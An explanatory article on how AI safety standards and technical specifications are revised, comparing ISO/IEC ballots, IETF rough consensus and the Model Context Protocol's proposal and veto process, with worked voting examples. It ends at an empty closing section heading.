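# How AI safety standards are changed: proposals, versions, appeals and the rules for amending the rules

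## What a change process is and which AI rules have one

A change process is the procedure an organisation uses to revise its own written rules. Someone proposes new wording, someone with authority accepts or refuses it, and the organisation issues the new text. Every organisation that writes safety rules for artificial intelligence has such a procedure, though in some cases it may be little more than an executive approving an edit. Whether the organisation is an AI developer or a standards committee, the practical question is who must agree before a safety requirement is rewritten and who can stop the change.

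A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Weakening that rule in an international standard requires the agreement of committees from many countries, but a developer can weaken the same rule in its own policy alone, unless a law prevents this. Outsiders therefore have less reason to rely on the developer's version, even if the wording is identical.

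### Standards, specifications and conformity

A specification is a document stating requirements that a product, system or organisation can meet or fail to meet. A standard is a specification that a recognised body has adopted under a published procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard similarly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, uses the ISO and IEC definition in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024).

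Some scholars define standards more broadly. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cite a definition by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli that covers any rules by which expert bodies prescribe quality or performance, whether formally or just in practice. Under that definition, an industry group's guidance could count as a standard. The narrower definition is more useful for studying change because it includes a published procedure.

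The part of a specification that creates requirements is called the normative text, and the rest is explanation. Suppose a standard contains the sentence "the organisation shall test each model before release", with a note underneath describing some useful tests. A company has to test each model to conform, but it can ignore the note. Editing the note therefore matters much less than editing the sentence, and many change processes treat the two differently.

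Conformity means meeting the normative text, and a company can show it in several ways. Independent auditors can check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, explains in *AI governance and standards* (2025). A supplier can also declare in writing that it conforms. The World Trade Organization (WTO), in *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017), notes that this arrangement often depends on market surveillance, substantial penalties for false declarations and a suitable product liability regime. Either kind of evidence applies to one edition of the text, so after a substantive revision, a customer can learn little from an old certificate about whether the company meets the new requirements.

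### Four families of documents and who controls them

Formal standards are the most familiar kind of AI rule. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, which specify things like interfaces, data formats and test procedures, from management standards, which cover how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, requires an organisation that adopts it to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data and communicate with customers. It does not set a level of danger at which a model becomes unfit for release. National standards bodies control the text through a joint committee of ISO and IEC.

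In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk provisions of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The first standards have begun to leave the drafting stage. The Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es (2026), in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, reported that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI. That made it a harmonised standard, so those who follow it are presumed to meet the law. CEN and CENELEC share control with the Commission, because they adopt the text but the Commission can withhold the reference. Legislators also amended the Act itself in 2026, and it takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

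Open technical specifications work differently. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, describes how AI applications connect to outside tools and data sources. Anyone can publicly propose a change, and a small group of maintainers decides what goes in. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for interconnection standards in advanced AI, in contrast to railways, where a train cannot run on track of the wrong gauge. AI agents that call other companies' software have created some of that demand. The protocol is not a safety standard as such, but it covers matters that bear on safety, such as how a tool checks that a caller has permission.

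Governments also write frameworks. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use, after a process open to the private and public sectors, and NIST controls the text. Its 2024 standards plan illustrates how outsiders can take part in an agency's process. NIST published a draft in April, received 57 comments and revised the document, and its own Editorial Review Board approved the result in July. Commenters could persuade NIST but had no vote. The ICC observes that NIST's AI documents can originate in executive orders and laws, so a president or Congress can direct the agency to do further work.

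The last family consists of documents that AI developers draft, approve and apply to themselves. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model should respond to the people using it.

Outside rules have begun to affect this arrangement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define who holds four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people who hold these responsibilities must also get adequate resources, overseen by the company's management bodies. Outsiders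 may then be able to learn who in the company is responsible for a risk, though they still get no vote on the framework through these measures.

### Rules, and rules for changing rules

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart supplied the standard vocabulary for this subject in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagines a community with no legislature, courts or officials. It lives only by primary rules, which require or forbid actions. Nobody can settle a doubt about what the rules are. Disputes over whether someone has broken a rule drag on because nobody has the authority to end them. The rules are also static, changing only through slow growth, as habits become duties, or slow decay, as people stop objecting to breaches.

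Hart remedies each defect with a secondary rule, which is a rule about the primary rules. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count. Rules of adjudication empower someone to decide whether a rule has been broken. Rules of change empower a person or body to introduce new primary rules and remove old ones, and they may also set the procedure and limit that power.

The distinction applies easily to AI documents. "The company shall test each model before release" is a primary rule, while "The board may amend this policy by majority vote, thirty days after publishing a draft" is a rule of change. A reader who knows only the primary rule cannot tell how easily the company could drop it.

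Hart also noticed that change and recognition go together, since people need some mark, such as an official copy, to know that a change has properly taken place. In Hart's simplest case, an imaginary kingdom, whatever King Rex I enacts is law. A developer that can rewrite its safety policy at will, and whose policy is whatever its website shows today, is in a similar position to Rex. The parallel is limited because Hart was explaining legal systems, which are backed by courts. Most AI standards are voluntary, and a company that dislikes a revision can often stop following the standard.

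Hart's secondary rules are about primary rules, but a policy can also have amendment rules, which are rules about changing the change process. Suppose the board in the example wants to abolish the thirty-day wait. An amendment rule would determine whether it may do so, and how. If the policy has no such rule, the board can presumably remove the wait as easily as it can edit anything else, so the wait wouldn't protect anyone against a determined majority.

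Decisions at this level are meta-governance, meaning decisions about how governing decisions are made. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum adopted Rules of Procedure for its functioning and decision-making at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. The Forum also elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial ones. Choices like these shape later advice on issues that nobody has raised yet.

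### Three sources of legitimacy

A rule or decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, including those who argued against it. Political scientists usually judge legitimacy by participation, procedure and results. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, credits the criteria of participation and results to Fritz Scharpf. In 1999, Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, the participatory quality of the process that leads to a rule, from output legitimacy, the rule's capacity to solve problems. Both terms came from the systems theory of David Easton, who had largely left out what happens inside the political system. Schmidt addressed this gap with throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to organised civil society.

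For the requirement to test models, input legitimacy would depend on whether small developers and the people exposed to the risk had a say. Throughput legitimacy would depend on whether the committee published its drafts and answered objections. Output legitimacy would depend on whether the tests catch dangerous models. Schmidt concedes that the boundaries between these types are sometimes unclear. A civil society group may supply input when it presses its members' concerns from outside, and become part of the throughput once it participates directly in making decisions.

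Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good procedure is an indispensable source of legitimacy but no substitute for participation or results. That seems right for safety rules, since a well-run consultation does not make up for a test that misses the danger it was meant to find. Scharpf thought that the EU had to rely on results because it lacked the common identity that gives participation its force. International standards bodies are in a similar position because they have no electorate.

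The available evidence on these bodies' work on AI standards is mixed. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who use standards as well as people who write them, because the writers have an interest in their own institutions. The interviewees credited the international bodies with robust processes, broad international representation and a record of influential standards. They were less confident about participation in practice and about the bodies' ability to handle questions that depend on values and keep pace with the technology. The study used fairness in language models as its case study, so its findings may not apply to every safety topic.

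Outsiders often cannot check such claims or find out who had to agree. Roberts and Ziosi used interviews partly because many institutions publish very little about which organisations proposed a standard or helped to draft it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

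### The WTO's six principles as a checklist

Trade law offers a more practical list for auditing a procedure than the three sources of legitimacy, which are too abstract. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade (TBT) encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, so it matters which standards count as international. In 2000 the committee overseeing the agreement adopted six principles for developing such standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years.

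| Principle | What a standards body should do | What to ask about a change |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce planned work early, supply drafts to members on request, allow time for written comments, publish the result promptly | Could outsiders see the proposal while it was still possible to amend it? |
| Openness | Admit relevant bodies from all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage, including the review of existing standards | Who may propose, discuss and vote? |
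| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region; seek to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments | Did anyone have to answer the objections? |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory, market and scientific developments; have a procedure for finding obsolete standards | Whose job is it to notice that a requirement is out of date? |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies | Does the new text conflict with one that people already follow? |
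| Development dimension | Find tangible ways for developing countries to take part | Can participants with little money attend and be heard? |

The principles apply to revisions as well as first drafts. The WTO text lists "revision of the international standard" among the matters that call for impartiality. Weiss (2016), in an article for the standards body ASTM International, interprets the decision to mean that the process for developing a standard is critical, rather than the name of the body behind it. ASTM has an obvious interest in that interpretation, since it competes with better-known institutions, but the wording of the principles supports it. The same interpretation justifies trying the checklist on documents outside the formal system.

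The committee wrote the principles for international standards bodies, so they do not oblige an AI company or a national agency to consult anyone about its own framework. For those frameworks, the principles serve only as a yardstick. They require that members have an "adequate" period for comments but do not specify a number of days, and they set no voting threshold.

### Stability and the need to update

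People who rely on a specification also need to know what it will require of them next year. Stability is how well they can predict this, and even a legitimate change can reduce it.

ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI concepts, shows how both keeping and changing a standard can cause problems. It dates from 2022, just before chatbots built on large language models became mass-market products, and Roberts and Ziosi report work to add terms for advanced AI. Until the standard is updated, companies and auditors lack agreed words for the systems they most need to discuss. But after an update, a company that built its contracts and internal procedures on the old definitions has to check them again, and it may find that an unchanged requirement now covers a system it used to leave out.

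Mueller and Yoo point out that detailed specifications give developers clear guidance but become obsolete sooner, and that mechanisms for democratic accountability often slow the process down. But NIST warns that a standard written before the underlying science is ready may prove counterproductive or even technically incoherent, in which case its users face an early rewrite. Standards bodies try to manage these problems by regularly reviewing each standard and then revising, confirming or withdrawing it. The ICC considers these reviews a strength of the system but admits that standard-setting is often slow compared with the technology.

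Roberts and Ziosi propose that established standards bodies handle well-understood problems, while newer, more agile institutions work with them as partners and write the detailed technical specifications at the leading edge. The formal standards would then need fewer rewrites, but the requirements that change most often would move to organisations such as industry consortia. The WTO principles extend to technical work that an international standards body delegates under an agreement or contract, but a consortium that writes a specification on its own initiative has no such agreement to bring it under the principles.

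## How a change is proposed: requests for comments and enhancement proposals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a procedure for writing up proposed changes to specifications and getting them reviewed, and many software projects have copied it. An author posts an Internet-Draft, a working document open to public comment. If the draft gains enough support, the IETF publishes it as a Request for Comments (RFC) with a permanent number. The Model Context Protocol uses a procedure derived from this one.

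### From Internet-Draft to RFC

An Internet-Draft has no formal status, so an author can post a half-finished idea without committing anyone to it. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft expires if nobody changes it for more than six months, and posting a new version restarts that period. Abandoned drafts therefore expire without anyone having to reject them, but an author who keeps posting new versions can keep a draft active for years.

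A draft must stay posted for at least two weeks before anyone can recommend it for approval as a standard. The recommendation normally comes from a working group, a team responsible for one topic. An individual can also go directly to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves standards. The public then gets at least four weeks for final comments, rather than the usual two, presumably because no working group has examined the draft.

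Nobody edits an RFC after publication. Each new version of a standard gets its own RFC number, and so does a reissue that only corrects a typing error. A contract that cites an RFC by number will therefore still refer to the same words in ten years.

The disadvantage is that the rules on one subject can be spread over many documents. Salz and Bradner's Internet-Draft, for example, would replace seven RFCs about the IETF's own procedure, the oldest from 1996. Until the IETF approves a replacement, a newcomer has to read the original and work out which later documents changed it. The draft will expire on 25 December 2026 unless someone posts a new version.

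### Why an RFC may not be a standard

The IETF gives each RFC a status, and only some statuses make it a standard.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | The specification is stable and has had significant review, but usually nobody needs to have built it yet |
| Internet Standard | At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful experience |
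| Best Current Practice | The community agrees on a principle or a way of doing things, including the IETF's own procedures |
| Informational | The IETF published the document for general information |
| Experimental | The document records part of a research or development effort |
| Historic | A newer specification has replaced this one, or it is obsolete for another reason |

Salz and Bradner write that Informational, Experimental and Historic RFCs "are not Internet Standards in any sense". If an AI company described its method for labelling AI-generated text in an Informational RFC, it could truthfully tell customers that the method "is an RFC", and many would think the IETF had made it a standard. Even a Proposed Standard may have no record of working in practice.

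The IESG can also change an RFC's status while its text stays the same. It can promote a Proposed Standard to Internet Standard without issuing a new RFC, or declare an old standard Historic. Readers therefore have to look up an RFC's current status as well as its number.

### How software projects adapted the idea

Developers of the programming language Python propose major changes in Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). Each PEP describes a change, argues for it, and gets a number while people are still debating it. The elected Python Steering Council then decides whether to accept it. In March 2026 the council accepted PEP 803, on compatibility between builds of Python (Python Steering Council, 2026). In June it was preparing a rejection notice for PEP 797, and it confirmed that it does not update PEPs it has already accepted.

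Rejected proposals stay public, so someone with a similar idea can find out why the earlier one was rejected. The discussion thread *[REJECTED] PEP 605* still contains the arguments over a plan for more frequent Python releases and an explanation of how the authors revised it.

The Rust programming language calls its change proposals RFCs. An author submits one as a pull request, which is a request to merge new text into a project's shared files and comes with a public discussion thread. The name can mislead people who know the IETF, where an RFC is the published result.

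The Model Context Protocol adopted Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) in July 2025. Its maintainers announced them as the main way "for anyone to propose changes" and credited Python's PEPs and Rust's RFCs as inspiration. At first, authors submitted SEPs as issues, which are essentially discussion threads, on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss software. That November, the maintainers explained that this made it difficult for reviewers to see what an author had changed and when (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The discussion also tended to split between the issue and a separate pull request with a different number.

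*PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025) proposed moving SEPs into pull requests. Cooper and Soria Parra submitted it as a SEP on 20 November 2025, and the Core Maintainers, the group responsible for the specification, accepted it eight days later by eight votes to none. Every SEP is now a file with a full revision history, which especially helps critics, who can check whether an author answered their objection or just reworded the disputed sentence.

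### When a SEP is necessary and what it contains

The Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) to add, change or remove a protocol feature, and for any change that could break existing software. Changes to the project's processes need one too, although amendments to its governance document have a separate procedure. Bug fixes, clarifications and new examples can go in an ordinary pull request.

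A SEP is also required for "anything controversial or with several plausible designs". This rule makes it harder to pass off a disputed change as a clarification, though someone still has to decide what counts as controversial.

Some SEPs create safety requirements. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) covers applications that install a tool on the user's computer with one click. An attacker could share a link that uses this feature to run harmful commands. Delimarsky proposed requiring applications to get the user's explicit consent before running any installation command. The SEP is now Final, the status for a completed change.

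Every SEP opens with a summary and a motivation, and it can be rejected for a weak motivation alone. The specification section must be detailed enough for separate teams to build software that works together. The author must also explain any incompatibility with existing software, describe the security implications or say there are none, and provide a working prototype before the Core Maintainers can accept the proposal.

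The rationale is the most useful part of a proposal for judging legitimacy. In it, the author must record the alternatives considered, the objections raised and the evidence of consensus. The author must also record dissenting opinions. Because the author supports the proposal, they may describe the case against it unfairly, but the discussion thread is public, so dissenters can compare the summary with what they wrote.

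### One proposal from submission to release

SEP-2567 is a worked example in the guidelines. The proposal removed sessions, which let a server store information from earlier in a connection, such as the items a shopper had put in a basket.

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) argued that applications differed in how long they kept a session open. ChatGPT started a new session each time it used a tool, so a shopping basket could vanish before the next item was added. Most desktop applications kept one session open until the user closed the program, so separate conversations could end up sharing a basket. Under Alexander's proposal, the server gives each basket an identifier, and the AI model includes that identifier whenever it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) pointed out that, with a companion change, this also lets an operator send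 any request to any copy of a server.

SEP-2567 had a forerunner, SEP-1442, which opened on 8 September 2025, according to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, reported that a working group at one stage wanted to remove sessions from the core protocol but keep them as an optional extension. On 9 March 2026, Soria Parra's *The New MCP Roadmap* listed the session model among the project's priorities, which meant faster review for proposals about it. Alexander created SEP-2567 two days later.

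According to Alexander's rationale, making sessions optional would not have been enough. An application can save time by fetching a server's list of tools once and sharing it among several AI agents. If some servers still used sessions, the application couldn't know in advance whether a list was safe to share. An application running ten agents, each using the same five servers, would have to fetch fifty lists instead of the five it could fetch without sessions.

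The SEP also responds to "anticipated objections". One is that a model might forget an identifier or get it slightly wrong. Alexander replies that current models already carry file paths and web addresses through conversations reliably. Another is the security risk that anyone who finds a basket's identifier in a chat log might be able to use the basket. A server with logins can check who is making the request. For servers without logins, Alexander recommends identifiers that are too random to guess and that eventually expire. But this advice is not part of the normative text, so a server can conform without following it.

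Alexander does not attribute these objections to anyone. A reader would have to read the pull request to learn whether actual critics raised them and found the answers convincing.

Each SEP needs a sponsor, who reviews it, requests changes and presents it to the Core Maintainers. SEP-2567 lists Alexander as both author and sponsor. Cooper and Soria Parra's rules allowed this, because they required only that a sponsor be a Maintainer or Core Maintainer. The Core Maintainers still had to accept the proposal, but the rules did not guarantee an independent review before it reached them.

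After an SEP is accepted, its author writes the new wording of the specification and completes a reference implementation, which is a working example of the change. The current guidelines also require an automated test for any change that affects how software behaves, and every "must" and "should" in the proposal needs a matching check or a documented exception. The sponsor confirms that this work is done and marks the SEP Final.

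According to a post on the Agentic AI Foundation site, the maintainers settled the contents of the next release on 21 May 2026. SEP-2567 reached Final status before that release came out on 28 July. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the removal of sessions first among the major changes. The whole process took about twenty weeks from Alexander's submission. SEP-2567 gives no acceptance date or vote count, although Cooper and Soria Parra's SEP gives both.

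A Final SEP is a frozen record, like an RFC. An RFC on the standards track is itself the specification that developers follow, whereas a SEP explains why the maintainers changed the specification, which is a separate document. If a SEP and the specification later differ, developers should follow the specification.

### Who can submit, sponsor and close a proposal

The project has tightened its conditions for proposals since 2025.

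| Question | Rules in late 2025 | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit? | Anyone | Anyone can write a SEP, but authors outside the project's GitHub organisation need a working group lead or sponsor to open the pull request |
| Who must sponsor? | One Maintainer or Core Maintainer | A working group or, exceptionally, the Core Maintainers as a group |
| Who can close it? | Core Maintainers, after six months without a sponsor | Core Maintainers, after 180 days without a sponsor; working group leads can also close proposals in their area |

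The time limit resembles the IETF's but is harder for authors to meet. An author can keep an Internet-Draft from expiring by posting a new version, but the project can close a SEP however often its author improves it, unless the author finds a sponsor. The author can revive a closed SEP, but only with a sponsor.

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for groups, working group leads can close a Specification Enhancement Proposal that does not fit the project's roadmap, but they must document their reasons, and the author can appeal to the Core Maintainers. The same rules let a working group approve a proposal by announcing it and waiting five to ten days for objections. Any voting member can block it, but becoming a voting member requires three months of sustained participation, useful contributions, a nomination and no objection from the leadership. An engineer whose employer depends on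 the protocol will find these requirements much easier to meet than a researcher who wants to fix one security problem.

Security proposals to the Model Context Protocol project may need an extra step. The project's Security Interest Group examines them and passes the sound ones to the working group or SEP that covers the subject. Because an interest group cannot sponsor a SEP, a security researcher may have to persuade the working group that designed the feature.

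The maintainers can reasonably defend these restrictions on the grounds that they don't have time to review everything. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of March 2026 described full Core Maintainer review of every SEP as a bottleneck. Discussion in a working group can also save an outsider from spending months on an idea that was never going to succeed.

But the Core Maintainers write the roadmap, so before anyone submits a proposal, they have already influenced which ones will get attention. Under the November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), proposals outside the priority areas will probably wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. According to the newer Model Context Protocol guidelines, each release's managers now order the review queue first by fit with the roadmap and then by date.

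The new conditions also affect proposals that were already open. Authors keep their pull requests and any decisions already made, but they need a group's sponsorship before their next formal review. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced two releases a year, with proposals that miss the deadline waiting for a later release. An author who now has to find a sponsoring group could easily lose six months.

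### Do outsiders have real influence?

The published figures don't show whether proposals from outsiders succeed as often as those from insiders. The Model Context Protocol index lists 46 SEPs, 45 Final and one Accepted. It shows no failures because the project normally merges a SEP into its files only once the SEP is Final, so unsuccessful proposals stay in closed pull requests. An earlier version of the index, in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, had 32 Final entries, four Accepted and none rejected.

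SEP numbers don't show how many proposals have been made, because each SEP takes the number of its pull request and ordinary corrections use up numbers too. SEP-2567, for example, was nowhere near the 2,567th SEP. *MCP in 2026* (2026), a post on a personal website, mentions "dozens" of active SEP discussions in late May 2026. If that's right, the number of proposals open at one time was close to the number that have ever succeeded. Many of the open proposals must have been waiting or heading for failure, but this doesn't show who made them.

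Individual cases give mixed evidence. *Elicitation Enum Schema Improvements and Standards Compliance* (chughtapan, 2025) proposed changes to how servers ask users to choose from a list. The proposal dates from 11 August 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) release of 25 November included it. The author gives only a username, so it's hard to tell whether the proposal came from an outsider. Neither this SEP nor Delimarsky's on installation security lists a sponsor. The early records may be incomplete, or the maintainers may have applied the sponsorship rule loosely at first.

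Insiders, however, have sometimes sponsored their own work. Examples include Alexander's SEP, Cooper and Soria Parra's new submission process, and Soria Parra and Novotny's rules on how contributors become maintainers. So people who already had authority in the project wrote and sponsored some of the rules for how others can gain it.

A proper test would require identifying who wrote each closed pull request and who employed them, then comparing success rates. Even this could underestimate outsiders' influence, because it would miss anyone who persuaded a maintainer to propose a change for them.

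## How a change is approved: ballots, consensus calls and lead maintainers

ISO and IEC decide on a proposed change by counting the votes of national standards bodies. In the IETF, the chair of a working group judges whether the group has dealt with the objections, without counting votes. In the Model Context Protocol project, the Core Maintainers vote, but the Lead Maintainers can veto the result. Whether a given level of support is enough therefore depends on the organisation.

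### National ballots at ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC's *Directives, Part 1* (2026) sets out the voting rules for international AI standards. The current edition came into force on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) explained in a letter to its members that this edition replaces the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology, with one set of rules.

In joint committees each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts after weighing domestic interests. A national body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member), which obliges it to vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer (O-member), which lets it comment and attend. Every national body can vote in the two formal ballots on a draft, even if it has neither status. Companies have no vote, so a company that wants a different requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 has to persuade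 national bodies, starting with its own. Multinationals may have an advantage, since they can send experts to committees in several countries.

P-members can start a revision by a simple majority of those voting, or by two-thirds if it would widen the standard's scope. The new text then goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | Consensus in the working group |
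| Committee | National bodies comment, normally for eight weeks | The committee's chair finds consensus among P-members |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote, over 12 weeks | The draft passes a double test |
| Approval | All national bodies can vote on the final text, over six weeks | The final text passes the same double test |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and issue the standard | No further vote |

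At the committee stage, the chair and the committee's manager judge whether an important part of the affected interests still opposes the draft on a substantial issue. Opponents have a right to a hearing, and the leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition. If this fails, the leadership can record the opposition and proceed. A two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle doubt about a revised draft.

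Vote counting begins at the enquiry stage. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those of observers and other national bodies, are against. Abstentions don't count, and ISO/IEC encourage a national body to abstain if its country has no agreed view. Negative votes without technical comments don't count either, so opponents have to explain what is wrong with the text.

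The two-thirds test stops observers from outvoting the countries that do most of the work. Suppose the P-members split 12 to 8 in favour and 12 observers all vote yes. The draft passes the one-quarter test, because only 8 of the 32 votes are negative, but it fails overall because only 60% of the P-members support it. The one-quarter test lets a little over a quarter of the voters block a draft that most countries want.

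A draft that passes the enquiry ballot and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. CEN and CENELEC have also decided to let some delayed AI standards skip the final vote. If the committee makes technical changes, it normally sends the final text to another ballot. Nobody can change the technical content at that point, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review. A country that finds a serious mistake this late must either vote against the whole document or accept the mistake until someone revises it.

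ISO also announced a stricter time limit, under which it will automatically cancel projects that don't reach approval within 36 months. Projects for an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The limit should discourage committees from letting work stall, but it may also give opponents of a revision a reason to delay, because cancellation leaves the old text in place.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

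An IETF chair couldn't run a ballot like this, because the IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and take part as an individual, so there is no list of people entitled to vote. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz et al., 2026), a draft of new rules for these groups, keeps participation open and retains rough consensus as the core rule.

Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that rough consensus requires the group to genuinely consider each technical objection, then either change the draft or give a reason for leaving it alone. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy, but not if the group ignored an objection.

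Resnick imagines a group of more than 100 people who broadly support a new protocol. A few of them warn that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when it does, but nobody answers them. A hundred people then write to say the document is ready, but there is still no consensus, because the congestion problem remains open.

In the opposite case, all but one of a handful of experts agree on a design. The objector prefers a more elegant algorithm, and the others reply that the existing one is well understood and works acceptably, even on the objector's own hardware. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. When the chair asks them for new information, none of them replies. Resnick argues that the chair can still declare rough consensus, with five people for the design and a hundred against. It is much easier for a company to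 get a hundred employees to send an email than to supply them with a hundred new arguments.

The wording of the chair's question matters too. If a chair asks whether everyone is happy with data format A, people who only prefer format B will object. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone cannot live with A, and why, which helps separate preferences from real defects. Chairs also have to watch for false agreement. An exhausted objector may give up, or two people may each drop a valid objection in return for the other's silence, leaving both problems in the document.

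Chairs sometimes ask people at a meeting to hum for or against an option, to gauge opinion and decide which objections to discuss first. The hum isn't supposed to settle the question, and Resnick worries that some chairs treat it as an anonymous vote.

This system gives the chair a lot of power, because the chair decides whether the group has answered an objection. That decision takes technical knowledge, and the person who objected may well think the chair got it wrong. They can appeal, as happened in a dispute over post-quantum encryption. Resnick admits that an appeals body would find the case with a hundred opponents incredibly difficult to sort out.

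Resnick's account also has limited formal weight because it is an Informational RFC. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that an earlier version offered "fundamental enhancements to existing IETF practice" instead of clarifying it, and pointed to an older IETF text under which the "dominant view" of the group should prevail. The published RFC acknowledges that it departs from this description. RFC 2418, the Best Current Practice on working groups, also states that 51% of a group is not rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough. A chair who relies on headcounts can therefore cite a document with a higher status than Resnick's.

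### Lead maintainers and the veto

The Model Context Protocol's governance document sets up a hierarchy. Maintainers look after particular areas, such as documentation or a working group. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and can overrule a Maintainer by majority vote. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by either group, and appoint and remove the Core Maintainers.

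The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, belong to the Core Maintainer group along with six others. The document calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title that other open-source projects have used.

A veto can normally only stop a change. The power of appointment could go further, because if the Core Maintainers kept refusing a change that the Lead Maintainers wanted, the Lead Maintainers could replace some of them. Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning publicly, but the document doesn't limit the grounds for a veto or specify whether one Lead Maintainer can veto a decision that the other supports.

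Maintainers serve as individuals with no term limit, and no company has a reserved seat. A Core Maintainer who changes jobs keeps the position, and the old employer cannot name a replacement. But the governance document does not cap how many maintainers can work for the same company, so this rule only partly protects against a dominant employer.

Letting the Lead Maintainers overrule the Core Maintainers makes responsibility clear and allows quick decisions. If the Core Maintainers approved a feature with an obvious security hole, the Lead Maintainers could stop it without another ballot. But a business that builds on the protocol has to trust the Lead Maintainers' judgement, and a change of Lead Maintainer could affect that business more than any single vote.

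### One vote under different rules

Suppose a committee of 30 members votes on a proposal to require outside testing of AI models. Twenty vote for it, seven vote against and three abstain.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC International Standard | 20 of 27 in favour (74.1%); 7 of 27 against (25.9%) | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 20 of 30 in favour (66.7%) | Passes exactly |
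| IETF rough consensus | None possible | Depends on the objections |
| Model Context Protocol | The count alone is not enough | Depends on whether the Lead Maintainers use their veto |

If all 30 are P-members, nobody else votes and all seven opponents give technical reasons, the ISO/IEC ballot has 27 votes to count after the three abstentions are excluded. The proposal passes the two-thirds test but fails the one-quarter test, because seven is slightly more than a quarter of 27. When only P-members vote, the one-quarter test is always the harder one, so a draft needs at least 75% of the counted votes.

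The proposal would have passed with one more yes vote, from either an abstaining member or an observer, because the opponents would then have had 7 of 28 votes, exactly the one-quarter allowed. It would also have passed if one opponent had left out technical comments, because that vote would not have counted and the result would have been 20 to 6.

The committee can also put the text to a new ballot as a Technical Specification, a type of ISO/IEC document for subjects that are still developing. A Technical Specification must not conflict with an existing International Standard. Like an International Standard, it can contain requirements, but it needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so the same 20 to 7 split would be enough. A customer who sees a requirement for outside testing in an ISO/IEC document should therefore check which kind of document it is.

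Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, the denominator stays at 30, so a change needs 20 votes in favour. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, whereas in an ISO/IEC ballot it is neutral.

The chair can't determine rough consensus from a 20 to 7 vote, because the count doesn't show whether every objection has been answered. Suppose the seven opponents argue that outside laboratories can't keep the models secure, and nobody responds. There is no rough consensus, and there would be none even if only one person had raised the problem. But if supporters have described adequate security measures and the seven only repeat their objection, the chair can declare rough consensus.

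### Does commercial conflict slow agreement?

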